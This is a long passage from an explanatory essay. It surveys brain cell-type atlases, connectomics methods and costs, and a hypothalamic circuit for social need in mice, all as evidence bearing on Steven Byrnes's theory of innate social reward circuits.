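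Uneven sampling doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Sampling more cells might produce more clusters, but Yao and colleagues profiled far more cells from the cortex and related structures than from the hypothalamus, yet found more clusters in the hypothalamus. They also lost cells from the midbrain and hindbrain, which probably led to an undercount in those regions.

The diversity of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem may partly reflect their many tiny compartments, each with a few types of its own. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues found more clusters in a single cortical area than in many single nuclei of the hypothalamus. But different types are also mixed together at close range. Zhang and colleagues counted the subclasses of neuron among each cell's 50 nearest neighbors and found substantially more in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain.

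A harder problem is that hypothalamic clusters tend to differ from each other in fewer genes than cortical clusters do, so a stricter standard for what counts as a type would merge more of the hypothalamic ones. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true cell types. The imbalance persists, however, at the next levels up, which are coarser. The groupings that hold about 73% of the clusters also hold 232 of the 338 subclasses, or 69%.

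Some clusters might also be temporary states of a single cell type. Time of day doesn't seem to produce such clusters, since Yao and colleagues collected over a million cells during the mice's dark phase and found no cluster made up only of those cells. Langlieb and colleagues leave open how many of their clusters are fixed in development and how many change with what an adult animal goes through.

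So the surplus of types is probably real, but it supports only part of Byrnes's picture. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that these regions are ancient because they handle survival functions such as feeding, reproduction and metabolism, and that evolution has kept many dedicated cell types in them with little change. That fits innate logic in the Steering Subsystem very well. It doesn't show that the logic computes rewards, because a circuit that controls breathing or releases a hormone may need specialized cells too.

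The pattern is even weaker evidence that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists could argue that inborn cortical modules use the same few cell types but connect them differently, which an atlas would not show.

### Gene use and function

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly asked why each reward function would need a different cell type. Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, sympathizes with the question because he used to think of cell types as an "implementation detail". A computer, for example, runs thousands of different rules on identical transistors.

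The likely answer is that the genome has few other ways to encode a rule. An innate circuit has to connect particular inputs to particular outputs without learning, and growing neurons recognize their partners by the molecules they carry. If two neighboring neurons use exactly the same genes, the genome can't easily connect them to different partners. Yao and colleagues have indirect support for this. Using only 534 transcription factors, the genes that switch other genes on and off, a program assigned cells to the right subclass 94% of the time, compared with 98% using all 8,460 marker genes. Since transcription factors also establish cell identities during development, many of the types probably reflect a genetic plan.

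Still, a cell type doesn't always correspond to a single behavior. In the preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes suspects the social attention reflex might be, earlier work on house mice identified one type that becomes active during parenting, another during mating, and two more during both. TheScienceBreaker's *How does the brain orchestrate survival* describes a similar result from the paraventricular nucleus, where researchers found that different combinations of the same cell types encode different survival behaviors.

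If social drives work like that, the silencing experiment that could test Byrnes's theory might give misleading results. Silencing one cell type might slightly weaken several drives without abolishing any, even if the drives were entirely innate.

Clustering software may also miss rare cell types. *DR-GEM enables self-supervised machine learning for single-cell embeddings and annotations* tested the standard clustering method on data from the mouse preoptic area that experts had already labeled. The rarest type, a cell found around small blood vessels, made up just under 1% of the data. The standard method didn't separate it from the rest, but the paper's own method did. Standard clustering could likewise miss a small group of neurons that registers enemies.

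### Candidates and genetic handles

An atlas narrows the search for some parts of Byrnes's circuit. The friend/enemy parameter requires two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, so the candidates must release an inhibitory transmitter, and the atlases list the likely transmitters of every cell type. Byrnes's candidate for the arousal multiplier is the locus coeruleus, where Yao and colleagues found only one cluster that releases noradrenaline, the area's characteristic transmitter. Experimenters could perhaps treat those neurons as a single unit.

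Experimenters can also use the marker genes to target a cell type. For instance, they can give a mouse an extra gene that makes neurons fire in response to light, but that works only in cells that use certain marker genes. Shining a light into the brain then activates only that type. Langlieb and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of genes that singles out each type. It succeeded for 93% of the types and needed a median of three genes. Within a single brain region, one or two genes are enough for twice as many types as across the whole brain.

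This could let researchers study many new cell types, since Langlieb and colleagues note that modern methods have barely been used on a substantial fraction of the types on their list. The tools may eventually work in other species too. The 2026 basal ganglia atlas includes a set of modified viruses that target particular cell types. The viruses carry enhancers, stretches of DNA that turn a gene on only in certain cells, which researchers chose using data from several species. An equivalent set for the hypothalamus would let experimenters test social circuits in monkeys, whose social lives are closer to ours.

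### Mice with different social lives

Marblestone also suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* (Chen, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) does this with two species that separated only about two million years ago. In the monogamous species, fathers care for their pups nearly as much as mothers do, while fathers in the promiscuous species provide little or no care. These differences are heritable.

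The team sequenced nuclei from six males and six females of each species and sorted 52,121 neurons into 53 clusters. Both species had essentially the same clusters. What differed was the number of cells in four of them:

| Type of neuron | More common in | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin | Promiscuous species | 1.6 |
| Oxytocin | Promiscuous species | 1.6 |
| One that uses the genes *Tac1* and *Prok2* | Monogamous species | 3.4 |
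| One that uses the genes *Gal* and *Th* | Monogamous species | 1.6 |

In house mice, the last type becomes active when an animal encounters pups, and it probably belongs to a population of neurons that make fathers groom their pups when experimenters activate them. The more caring species has more of these cells. The vasopressin result fits earlier work from the same group, which traced differences in nest-building between the two species to differences in how strongly they express the vasopressin gene.

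Chen and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold to pick candidates, intending to check them afterwards. By staining brain tissue, they confirmed the vasopressin and oxytocin differences, and found a larger oxytocin difference than the sequencing had suggested. They had no equally good stain for the *Gal*/*Th* type, so that result rests on the sequencing alone. The study also made only one comparison, between two species that differ in many ways besides parenting, and any of those ways could be related to a difference in cell numbers.

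The finding is nonetheless encouraging for Byrnes's program. If evolution can turn an absent father into a devoted one partly by changing the number of cells of an existing type, then related species may share a social circuit but differ in its settings. Byrnes similarly explains differences between people by one circuit with varying levels of arousal. Comparing many such species pairs could show which cell types consistently vary with which social habits, and those types would be good places to look for the circuits he has in mind.

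### How well mouse and human types match

Mouse experiments can only help explain human social instincts if people have roughly the same types of cells as mice. Tadross and colleagues compared each type of human neuron with the mouse types, using only genes that both species have. They found no mouse match for 131 of the 413 human types (32%) and no human match for 70 of the 320 mouse types (22%).

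The mismatch arises partly because the two atlases don't cover exactly the same tissue. But in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both sampled well, 30 of 91 human cell types had no match. The dorsomedial hypothalamus, which is in this region, seems to have a greater variety of certain neurons in humans than in mice.

Much of the human-mouse gap in these figures could come from the matching itself, so they don't measure the share of the hypothalamus that is uniquely human. Even between deer mice and house mice, Chen and colleagues failed to match 19 of 53 deer mouse clusters (36%), though they required only 15% of a cluster's cells to map to the same type. Some of the unmatched clusters may have come from differences in dissection, and others had no clear genetic signature. The two studies used different methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

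The donors' ages may also widen the gap. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* used neurons from six donors in Tadross and colleagues' data, and gives their ages as 63 to 94. Langlieb and colleagues' mice were eight weeks old.

Even when mice and humans share a cell type, it may work differently in each. POMC neurons, which help suppress appetite, are one example. In mice, some of them have the receptor for leptin, a hormone that signals body fat, and a separate set has GLP1R, the receptor that the obesity drug semaglutide acts on. In humans, the two receptors are largely on the same cells. A researcher who inferred the human circuit from mice would identify the right cell type and receptors but be wrong about which signals act on which cells.

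Something similar may be true of the cells that make oxytocin and vasopressin, which matter more for social behavior. Tadross and colleagues found a human cluster of vasopressin neurons that also expresses the oxytocin gene, along with two other genes that mark separate cells in mice. But the human neurons that make AgRP, a signal that promotes eating, match their mouse counterparts well. The human atlas has one type of AgRP neuron and the mouse atlas has five, but the human atlas contains only 373 of these neurons, compared with 5,244 in the mouse atlas, so finer divisions could easily have gone unnoticed.

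Mouse work can therefore suggest where to look in people and probably what kind of cell to look for. Finer details, such as what a cell responds to, need checking in human tissue. The human atlas can't yet settle many of these questions. It has too few donors to compare men with women. Tadross and colleagues also caution that a gene's absence from the data doesn't prove that the cell never uses it, because their methods are designed to show which genes a cell does use.

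### What gene use leaves out

Researchers can learn more about hunger than about social drives from a neuron's receptors. AgRP neurons have a receptor for ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases into the blood, and many POMC neurons have one for leptin, so someone who knew nothing else about these cells could guess that they track food and fat. No hormone in your blood signals that another person is pleased with you. That signal would have to come from other neurons, and Zhang and colleagues found that about 99% of neurons use one of the same two transmitters, glutamate or GABA. Finding receptors for these transmitters on a cell therefore tells researchers almost nothing about what the cell responds to.

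Researchers can fill part of this gap by measuring genes that switch on within minutes when a neuron fires. They can let a mouse care for pups, examine its brain soon afterwards and see which cell types were active. But a type might be active because it detects the pups, makes the mouse groom them, or keeps the mouse warm while it sits on the nest. To tell these apart, researchers have to trace those cells' connections and then switch the cells on and off in a living animal.

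## Wiring diagrams, from the fly brain to the mouse hypothalamus

Byrnes's social attention reflex and friend/enemy parameter each require a particular wiring pattern. A connectome maps the connections between neurons synapse by synapse, so researchers could search it for these patterns without first guessing where they are. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes hopes that, with a lot of luck, connectomics researchers will soon start mass-producing measurements of the tiny cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem. So far, they have mapped whole brains only in small animals such as worms and flies.

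### From slices to a wiring diagram

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the usual method, which begins after chemicals have fixed a dead animal's brain tissue in place:

1. Researchers cut the tissue into slices, typically 30 to 100 nanometers thick.
2. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers wide, so each pixel should cover only 10 to 20 nanometers.
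3. A computer lines up the images. If two neighboring slices don't match, the tracing software easily loses a thin fiber between them.
4. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses.
5. People correct the result. They rejoin neurons that the software has split and separate ones that it has merged.

A fiber one millimeter long can run through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can attach it to the wrong cell. This makes proofreading the most expensive step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting just the nearby branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 if the proofreader earns $10 an hour.

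Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, attributes more than 95% of a mouse connectome's cost to proofreading. Payne works at E11 Bio, a nonprofit developing a way to avoid most proofreading. The underlying figures come from the research charity Wellcome, which gives about $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. By those figures, proofreading is 86% to 95% of the total.

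### Twenty kinds of dopamine neuron in the fly

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, researchers published the complete wiring of a female's brain, based on 21 million images (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026). A map of a male's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

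The mushroom body, where flies learn what smells mean, is the part of the fly brain that matters most for Byrnes's program. About 2,000 neurons on each side of the brain represent smells, and each smell activates a different small set of them. Their fibers run through a series of compartments, and in each one they connect to output neurons that push the fly toward or away from the smell. Dopamine neurons reach the compartments from elsewhere. If dopamine arrives in a compartment while a smell is present, the connections between that smell's neurons and the compartment's output neurons change in strength, so the fly reacts differently to the smell next time.

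Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and as Marblestone points out in Asterisk, they send their signals to different compartments. They also respond to different combinations of the fly's internal states and, to some extent, to outside cues. So a fly can learn several things about one smell at once, each from a different dopamine signal. In contrast, a program that learns Othello needs only one reward number. A fly that learned the same way would need only one kind of dopamine neuron, sending the same signal to every compartment.

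Each compartment looks a lot like one of Byrnes's short-term predictors, with dopamine as its supervisory signal. Marblestone takes the fly as a sign that brains evolved ways to train many such predictors long ago. He says Byrnes expects people to have hundreds or even thousands of them, which is easier to believe when an animal with so few neurons has twenty compartments. But the fly evidence doesn't show what supervisory signals in humans respond to, or whether any respond to other people's feelings.

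Much of what researchers know about this system came from methods other than the connectome. They worked out most of the layout beforehand with light microscopes, and identified the dopamine by its chemistry. To find out which neurons produce learned attraction and which produce learned avoidance, they made particular ones fire while a fly smelled an odor, then watched whether it later approached the odor or fled. Electron microscope images alone would have shown 20 sets of fibers entering a learning center, but not which ones reward the fly. The connectome added a list of the inputs to every dopamine neuron, so experimenters know where to look for the events that set it off.

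### Comparing male and female flies

The two maps also allow a comparison like the one between species of deer mice, but with connections instead of cell counts. Male and female flies differ in innate social behavior: males court by singing with their wings, for instance, and the sexes fight differently. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports 289 neurons found only in males, 71 found only in females, and 138 that both sexes have but with different shapes and connections. (These numbers probably refer to types of neuron rather than individual cells.)

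About 90% of the male-only neurons express *doublesex* or *fruitless*, two genes that control sexual development. Most of the sex-specific neurons are in areas involved in combining information and making decisions, rather than in basic sensory or motor circuits. If social instincts in mammals work similarly, researchers should look for differences partway between the senses and the muscles, where Byrnes puts his circuit.

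But the comparison uses only one complete brain of each sex, and any two flies differ somewhat. Researchers will need many more connectomes to tell sex differences from individual variation, and making the male map took about four years.

### How far mammals have got

In April 2025, the MICrONS project published the largest detailed wiring diagram of mouse brain tissue, covering one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and, according to Princeton University (2025), more than half a billion connections. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded neurons' activity while the living mouse watched video clips, so it can compare many of the cells' activity with their connections.

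Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that the effort took seven years and involved more than 150 scientists, who worked from about 25,000 slices. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the axons, or output fibers, of only about 1,700 neurons, so most of the half billion connections still depend on uncorrected tracing. In the human sample, also about a cubic millimeter of cortex, 104 of about 16,000 cells had been proofread.

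The next projects are ten times larger. A Harvard-led team that includes Google is mapping 10 cubic millimeters of the mouse hippocampus with an original budget of $33 million. An Allen Institute team is mapping up to 10 cubic millimeters along a loop that connects the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. Both belong to a $150 million program that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started in 2023. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a change in NIH priorities seems to have affected the Harvard-led project's funding in early 2025, though the technical work appears to have continued without it.

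These volumes are mostly in what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem, and neither project targets the hypothalamus. The first full wiring diagram of a vertebrate hypothalamus will probably come from a zebrafish larva. Larvae have about 100,000 neurons, and by late 2025 researchers had imaged whole brains, finished the automated tracing, and begun proofreading. Other teams had already reconstructed part of the larval brainstem. A larval connectome could show how the circuits for an innate drive such as hunger connect to the rest of a vertebrate brain. It will be less useful for studying friendship or spite, because the larvae studied are usually about a week old and have a limited range of behavior.

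### Light microscopes, barcodes and automatic proofreading

Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve synapses, so expansion microscopy enlarges the brain tissue first. Researchers embed it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue evenly apart. A method called LICONN expands it about 16-fold, enough to trace neurons densely with a fairly standard microscope. LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours. That is less than a tenth of the speed of a top electron microscope, but those machines cost millions of dollars.

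E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses barcodes to reduce proofreading. Viruses deliver genes for 18 different proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them, which serves as its barcode. If a fiber disappears at a damaged slice and a fiber with the same barcode continues on the other side, software can match the two. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single color.

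Eighteen proteins allow 262,144 combinations, far fewer than a mouse's 70 million neurons, so E11 Bio will need more proteins. Delivery may be a harder problem. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells when researchers inject it into the blood, and any neuron left without a barcode is as difficult to trace as before.

Software may solve the proofreading problem without barcodes. In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, which proposes many ways to join fragments of neurons and scores how plausible the resulting shapes are. Its developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality electron microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a step change if it holds up on other data. The hypothalamus would be a fair test, because its dense patchwork of cell types may contain shapes that are rare in training data from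 cortex.

### What a whole brain would cost

Cost estimates for a mouse wiring diagram have fallen sharply in a few years. Wellcome published the standard estimate in 2023. Max Schons, who co-wrote the brain emulation report, compares that estimate with a much cheaper route in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. BetaNews quotes a rough guess for a human brain from Viren Jain of Google.

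| Who made the estimate | Brain | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | Mouse | $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading | Up to 17 years |
| Payne, 2024 | Mouse | At least 100 times less | 5 years |
| Schons | Mouse | $100 million | About 5 years |
| Jain, 2024 | Human | "Billions of dollars" | "Hundreds of years" |

Other writers cite different figures from the Wellcome report. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites an estimate of $10 billion and 15 years, while Zanichelli and colleagues cite the report for proofreading costs of more than $1 billion. Wages could explain much of the gap. Wellcome estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. That would cost about $2 billion at $10 an hour, or $21 billion at $210,000 per person per year.

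The newer estimates assume methods that work on small samples will also work on a whole brain. PRISM's 2025 test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. Payne plans to increase the volume roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, reaching a whole mouse brain would take almost five years, provided every year's target is met.

Schons's figure of $100 million is at least arithmetically possible. He gives PATHFINDER's proofreading speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's work, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. That would leave $26 million for everything else, including imaging, which Wellcome estimates would cost $200 million to $300 million by itself. His route therefore depends on cheap light microscopy as well as better software.

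The cost per neuron is falling too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it fell from $16,500 for the 1986 worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) extends the trend to about $1 by 2030. That projection requires a roughly 100-fold drop in five years, while the earlier 165-fold drop took nearly four decades.

Jain's figure for a human brain is probably too low for 2024 methods, because Wellcome's estimate for a mouse brain is already in the billions and a human brain is more than 2,000 times larger. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a calculation that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The raw images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, roughly an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025. *At a glance* uses a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome, or a little over $1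 per neuron.

In 2026, groups are still working toward a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain. The Allen Institute's five-year project uses two advanced microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging an entire mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a funded project that aims to go from the first vertebrate connectomes "to the mouse and beyond". Davi Bock, whose lab imaged the female fly brain, is working on a $19 million effort to make the technology more widely available.

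### What a connectome leaves out

The two cell groups that Byrnes proposes for friend and enemy could inhibit each other even if a finished connectome showed no connections between them. Many neurons release peptides, small chains of amino acids that drift through the tissue and act on any nearby cell with the right receptor, and a map of synapses does not show which cells those peptides reach.

Wiring diagrams leave out the signals that peptides and hormones carry outside synapses, and this matters more in the hypothalamus than almost anywhere else. Researchers name many hypothalamic cell types after the peptides those cells make, such as oxytocin and vasopressin. A diagram could also show every synapse on the hunger-promoting AgRP neurons and still miss ghrelin, a hormone that reaches them from an empty stomach.

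Measuring these chemicals in a living brain is also difficult. Studies have identified between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical signaling peptides. Researchers have reliable fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 signaling chemicals, including oxytocin.

Even where synapses exist, electron microscopy gives little information about what they do. It shows that two neurons connect, and a synapse's size is a clue to its strength, but it captures very little about which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors the next cell has. If Byrnes's two groups excited each other, they would switch on together, and a person would register as friend and enemy at once. In a bare wiring diagram, that circuit could look the same as the one he wants.

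A connectome also shows the brain at a single moment after death, so it doesn't include neural activity. The MICrONS team could record activity in the cells it later mapped because the cortex is at the surface of the brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only down to about 1.5 millimeters, and the hypothalamus is at the bottom of the brain. Electrodes can reach it, but even large experiments record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time. Researchers therefore can't record the activity of most of a mouse's hypothalamus during a social encounter and then map the same cells.

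Much can remain unknown about a nervous system even after its wiring has been mapped. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and its wiring diagram has been available since 1986, yet researchers are still proposing to stimulate the neurons systematically to find out how each one affects the others.

### How much can wiring explain anyway?

Defenders of connectomics can cite a 2024 simulation of the fly brain by a group at UC Berkeley, which used the brain's wiring and a record of which neurons excite and which inhibit. When the researchers sent a sugar signal into the simulated taste neurons, the activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced feeding and grooming responses. Researchers can apparently predict much about fast, innate reactions from these two kinds of data.

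Drives are harder to model. Extending the tongue toward sugar takes a fraction of a second, but hunger builds up over hours and changes how the whole animal behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, the slow chemical signaling that produces such changes. A reward function that depends on whether you're lonely or whom you like would probably rely heavily on neuromodulation.

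Molecular labels could supply some of the missing information. With LICONN, researchers can stain proteins in the same tissue they trace, which lets them tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. LICONN can also show gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopes usually miss. Its developers trained software to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone, so they may not have to stain for every protein. E11 Bio has imaged more than 20 separate labels in one sample and wants to use some of them to mark cell types. Marking cell types would connect a wiring diagram to the atlases of the hypothalamus, and through them to the genes for peptides and receptors.

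If one cell type makes a peptide and another has its receptor, researchers can at least list the two as a possible connection. They would still need to learn when the first cell releases the peptide and how far it spreads. The Allen Institute's electron microscopy project also aims to combine connectivity and gene expression in one atlas, according to its NIH grant record.

Wellcome concluded that a whole mouse connectome would be most useful alongside many smaller samples with molecular labels or activity recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the relationship between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure everything, and then applying it to mammals. This would help with the hypothalamus only if that relationship also holds for its peptides, and nobody knows yet whether it does.

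### Mapping only the hypothalamus

The program doesn't need a whole mouse brain to get started. The mouse hypothalamus takes up roughly 2% of the brain, or about 10 cubic millimeters, the same volume as the two large projects already under way. Scaling down the published figures gives a rough idea of the work:

| | Whole mouse brain | Hypothalamus |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with one advanced electron microscope | 80 years | 1.6 years |
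| Raw images | 1 exabyte | 20 petabytes |
| Proofreading with 2023 methods | 100,000 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Proofreading at PATHFINDER's reported speed | About 3,700 person-years | About 75 person-years |

Proofreading the hypothalamus with 2023 methods would cost between $140 million and $420 million, or 2% of Wellcome's estimate for the whole brain. At PATHFINDER's speed and $10 an hour, proofreading would cost only about $1.5 million, and most of the money would go to equipment, staff and tissue preparation. The $33 million budget for the same volume of hippocampus is probably a better guide than either number. Going by that budget, a hypothalamus project would cost tens of millions of dollars and take perhaps five years. Even if the hypothalamus were 3% of the brain, the estimate would stay in that range.

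That pays for one animal, and comparing males with females, or caring fathers with absent ones, would take at least two. Mapping a human hypothalamus would be a much larger project, since estimates of its volume range from about 1 to 4 cubic centimeters, or two to eight times the volume of a whole mouse brain.

A map of the hypothalamus alone would be good for finding local circuits. If the two groups of neurons that Byrnes proposes for friend and enemy are both there, the map would include their cell bodies and every synapse between them. The social attention reflex would be harder to trace because its inputs should come from detectors in the brainstem, whose fibers would enter the sample at its edge with nothing to identify them. A fiber from a face detector might look just like one from a neuron that tracks body temperature. Fibers from most of the short-term predictors would be equally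 hard to identify, because Byrnes places those predictors in the amygdala and other areas outside the hypothalamus.

Some of these fibers come from far away. Allen Institute researchers recently traced neurons from the locus coeruleus, the brainstem group that Byrnes suggests for the arousal signal. They found the longest brain cell anyone has measured in a mouse, as the institute's *out of the blue* describes. Extending a dense map to every such source would soon mean mapping most of the brain.

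Coarser methods could identify many of the fibers entering the hypothalamus. One microscope system can image an entire expanded mouse brain in 24 hours per color. Its resolution is too low to show synapses but high enough to follow long fibers from a small number of labeled cells. Another technique involves giving each neuron a random RNA sequence and looking for that sequence in distant regions. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes a plan to use this technique on hundreds of thousands of macaque neurons. The technique shows which regions a neuron reaches, but not which cells it contacts there. Researchers could combine this information with a dense map of the hypothalamus to work out where most of its inputs probably come from.

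Someone interested in a single drive can start without any of this, by using viruses to label the neurons that connect to one cell type involved in that drive.

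## The loneliness circuit in mice

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has traced one social drive this way, the need for company in mice, in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). Social homeostasis is the idea that animals regulate how much company they have, much as they regulate food and water. A hungry animal eats a lot at first and then stops. If company works the same way, a mouse that has been alone should seek a lot of contact at first and then seek less.

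### Time alone and the rebound

Liu and colleagues took adult sisters that had lived together and moved one into a cage by herself. After one, three and five days, she got ten minutes with the same cagemate. Observers timed how long she spent approaching, sniffing, grooming or crawling under the other mouse, and compared the total with her total from before the separation. The team calls an increase after isolation a social rebound. They used females because isolated males tend to fight or mate instead.

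All six strains of mouse showed a rebound, though its strength differed greatly between strains. The rebound grew the longer the mice were kept alone, beginning within the first twelve hours and leveling off after about five days. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. For later experiments the team mainly used FVB mice, which had the strongest rebound, and repeated many of the tests in C57 mice, which had a moderate one.

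Isolated mice didn't seem to be stressed or eager for anything new. They scored no higher than other mice on standard tests of anxiety and didn't investigate objects more. They also preferred a chamber with three cagemates to a chamber with one, while mice that lived in groups had no such preference.

More time alone doesn't always make mice seek more company. Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026), in *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, found that isolating juveniles for a long time left them less motivated to seek company and more afraid of it.

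### Finding the cells

Liu and colleagues studied the medial preoptic nucleus, a cell group in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus. They used a virus to make the neurons there glow when they fired. Because brain tissue scatters light, the team inserted a thin lens deep into the brain and attached a miniature microscope to the mouse's head. This method shows only the neurons just below the lens, but it shows them individually while the mouse moves freely.

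The mouse spent several minutes alone, several with a cagemate, and several alone again. For each neuron, the team in effect calculated how likely it was to be more active at a random moment with the cagemate than at a random moment alone. Neurons above 70% counted as reunion neurons and those below 30% as isolation neurons, provided the result also beat 95% of shuffled versions of the data.

Isolation neurons quieted promptly when the cagemate arrived and became active again when she left. An earlier version of the study, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2023), reported that 26% of the neurons that responded were isolation neurons and the rest were reunion neurons. The more active a mouse's isolation neurons were, the stronger its rebound. Reunion neurons showed no such relationship. After three days alone, FVB mice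 had about as many isolation neurons as C57 mice, but the FVB mice's neurons were more active, which fits the difference in rebound between the strains.

Neither group of neurons seemed to respond to general excitement. The team gave isolated mice food, a pup, a castrated male or an unfamiliar female, or held the mice up by the tail. None of these changed the neurons' activity as much as a returning cagemate did.

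To identify the cell types, the team stained brain tissue for a gene that switches on when neurons fire and for marker genes from an earlier atlas of the preoptic area. The isolation neurons matched one excitatory type, whose markers include the gene *Mc4r*. About 80% of the reunion neurons were inhibitory, and their best match was a type that uses the gene *Trhr*. When the team recorded only from neurons that use *Mc4r*, 67% of those that responded behaved like isolation neurons, three times the share among all preoptic neurons. The marker gene was therefore a good way to find isolation neurons, though a third of the responsive cells it picked out behaved differently.

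### Switching the cells on and off

To avoid those extra cells, the team used mice with an altered gene that lets a drug permanently mark whichever neurons are active over the next few hours. They gave the drug while the mice were alone, and a virus then made the marked excitatory neurons sensitive to light. Weeks later, they could switch on many of the cells that had been active during isolation. Giving the drug during a reunion let them do the same for neurons active then.

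| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Isolation neurons on, in mice that live in a group | More social contact, and avoidance of the place where the light is on |
| Isolation neurons on for 5 to 20 minutes before a meeting | A rebound, stronger after longer stimulation |
| Isolation neurons off, after real isolation | Weaker rebound |
| Reunion neurons on, after isolation | Weaker rebound |
| Reunion neurons on, in mice that live in a group | No change in contact, but a preference for the place where the light is on |
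| Reunion neurons off, after isolation | No change |

Most of these tests used fewer than a dozen mice, but the evidence for the isolation neurons is still strong, because switching them on produced the drive and switching them off weakened it. The place tests are especially relevant to a reward function because they show that mice try to escape activity in isolation neurons and seek activity in reunion neurons.

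If reunion neurons signal that the mouse has had enough company, silencing them should have prolonged the rebound, but the last result in the table shows that it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method missed some of the neurons, or that mice have other ways of registering that they've had enough. Either could be true, so the experiments show that these cells can end the rebound, but not that they are necessary for ending it.

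### Connections to discomfort, appetite and reward

The isolation neurons send fibers to many regions, and the team tested some of these connections separately by shining light on the ends of the fibers. Stimulating the fibers to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings, made mice avoid the place where this happened but didn't change how much they ate or socialized. Stimulating the fibers to the arcuate nucleus, which contains the AgRP and POMC neurons that control hunger, made mice eat less but didn't make them avoid the place or change how much they socialized.

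The social seeking seems to depend partly on oxytocin-releasing neurons, which also become active in isolation. Activating them while a mouse was alone strengthened its later rebound, and silencing them or blocking oxytocin receptors during isolation weakened it.

The effect on appetite is less certain than the others. Liu and colleagues' mice lost weight in isolation, but *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that mice ate more during short isolation. It is unclear why the two results differ.

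To find what controls the isolation neurons, the team used a modified rabies virus that travels backward across a single synapse and labels the cells that send them input. It labeled neurons in 12 regions, as well as reunion neurons next to the isolation neurons. Since most reunion neurons are inhibitory, company probably quiets the isolation neurons through this direct connection, although other inputs could contribute.

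Reunion neurons also send many fibers to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region whose dopamine neurons are central to reward. When three isolated mice met their cagemates again, dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens, one of that region's main targets. A drug that keeps dopamine active longer strengthened the rebound. Liu and colleagues presume that reunion neurons contribute to the dopamine release, but the evidence for this is the wiring. Understanding this connection matters most for Byrnes's program, because dopamine is the most likely way for the drive to train the rest of the brain.

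### Touch as the sign of company

A mouse needs some way to tell whether it is alone. FVB mice go blind but still rebound, and a sighted version of the strain rebounds just as strongly, so vision can't be essential. The team split a cage with a perforated divider, so that one mouse could hear and smell its cagemates but not touch them. After three days, it rebounded about as much as a mouse that had been completely alone. Mice with impaired pheromone sensing also rebounded and settled down as usual.

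The remaining candidate was touch. A drug that dulls touch neurons outside the brain made the rebound last longer, as if the mice got less from each contact. The team then tried to supply touch without company, an idea from Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys clung to a soft cloth "mother" instead of a wire one. After a day alone, FVB mice preferred running through a cloth-lined tunnel to a bare plastic one. Thirty trips through a tunnel lined with fake fur, which took about ten minutes, weakened their rebound when they next met a cagemate, while the same number of trips through a bare tunnel did not.

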